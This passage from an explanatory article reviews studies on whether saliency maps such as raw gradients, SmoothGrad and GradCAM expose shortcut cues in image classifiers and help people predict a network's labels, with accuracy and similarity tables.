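| Hand X-rays | Raw gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Hand X-rays | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Knee X-rays | Raw gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Knee X-rays | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
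| Dogs | Raw gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

Raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps both highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the network did not. On dogs, the raw gradient map was closer to the tag-only map for the normal network than for the network that relied on the tag. SmoothGrad separated the two networks better on hands and dogs but worse on knees, so smoothing had no consistent advantage. All the methods performed poorly on the blur. As with the watermarks on cats and dogs, some of the tag's brightness in the normal network's maps may be faithful.

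The last column simulates a user who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem in that case. Their numbers are hard to interpret. By their own rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean that two maps look only weakly alike, so the reliant network's maps did look different. But two sound networks can also have very different maps if they start from different random weights, so a user would not know that the difference was a warning. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes another way to score the detection of unknown cues, argues that some methods may be effective.

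Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants got a warning about possible irrelevant cues. For the reliant network, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, with or without the warning. SmoothGrad therefore made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the network. The median was 2 only for participants who got the warning and used a method that tests for named concepts, such as "tag". The study did not include raw gradient maps, so we can't tell from it what smoothing added.

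In 2025, Bacha and George reported that conventional saliency maps failed to expose shortcuts based on small patches. Their method traces a prediction back to regions of particular training images, where the patch is present. This avoids one of the problems in the worked case, that a map can't show the mark if the photograph doesn't contain it.

### Helping people predict a network

The best evidence for SmoothGrad comes from a test of whether maps help people predict what a network will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports data from 1,150 people online, 723 of whom are included in its three main analyses. In each of three training sessions, participants saw five images with the network's predictions, and usually a map, then predicted the network's label for seven new images without maps. Withholding the maps stopped people from reading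 the label off them.

One task used a network that relied on the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. Another used leaves from two plant families that are hard for a non-expert to tell apart. The third used a ResNet50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows accuracy after the last session and a utility score, which is accuracy relative to the group without maps, averaged over all three sessions.

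| Map | Huskies and wolves | Utility | Leaves | Utility | Foxes | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 1 | 78.6% | 1 | 58.8% | 1 |
| Raw gradient | 73.3% | 1.06 | 82.4% | 1.13 | 58.2% | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 1.20 | 86.3% | 1.13 | 61.4% | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 84.1% | 1.34 | 82.4% | 1.10 | 54.1% | 0.90 |
| Made without the network | 61.4% | 0.95 | 80.2% | 1.02 | 48.5% | 0.94 |

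SmoothGrad was the only method significantly better than no map on both of the first two tasks. The raw gradient was significantly better only on leaves. That doesn't prove that SmoothGrad beats the raw gradient, because one result can be significant and another not even when the difference between them is small. Each group had only about 30 people. On huskies, the coarser GradCAM maps scored higher than either SmoothGrad or the raw gradient.

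Colin and colleagues found that deletion test scores did not predict which maps would help people, and some of the least useful maps scored best. For huskies, simpler maps (those that compress into smaller files) tended to be more useful. Some of SmoothGrad's advantage may therefore come from its maps being easier to read, which is a legitimate benefit if they are also accurate enough to support correct predictions.

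No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this comparison with a vision transformer. The 65 students who rated maps for *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* did not have to predict anything. One praised a map because it "better matches the object", which is a judgement about the photograph as much as about the network.

Colin and colleagues tested six methods, and none helped with the foxes. They suggest this is because a map shows where to look but not what the network responds to there. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, a person still doesn't know whether the network responds to their length, shape or colour, and removing the specks around the ears wouldn't help.
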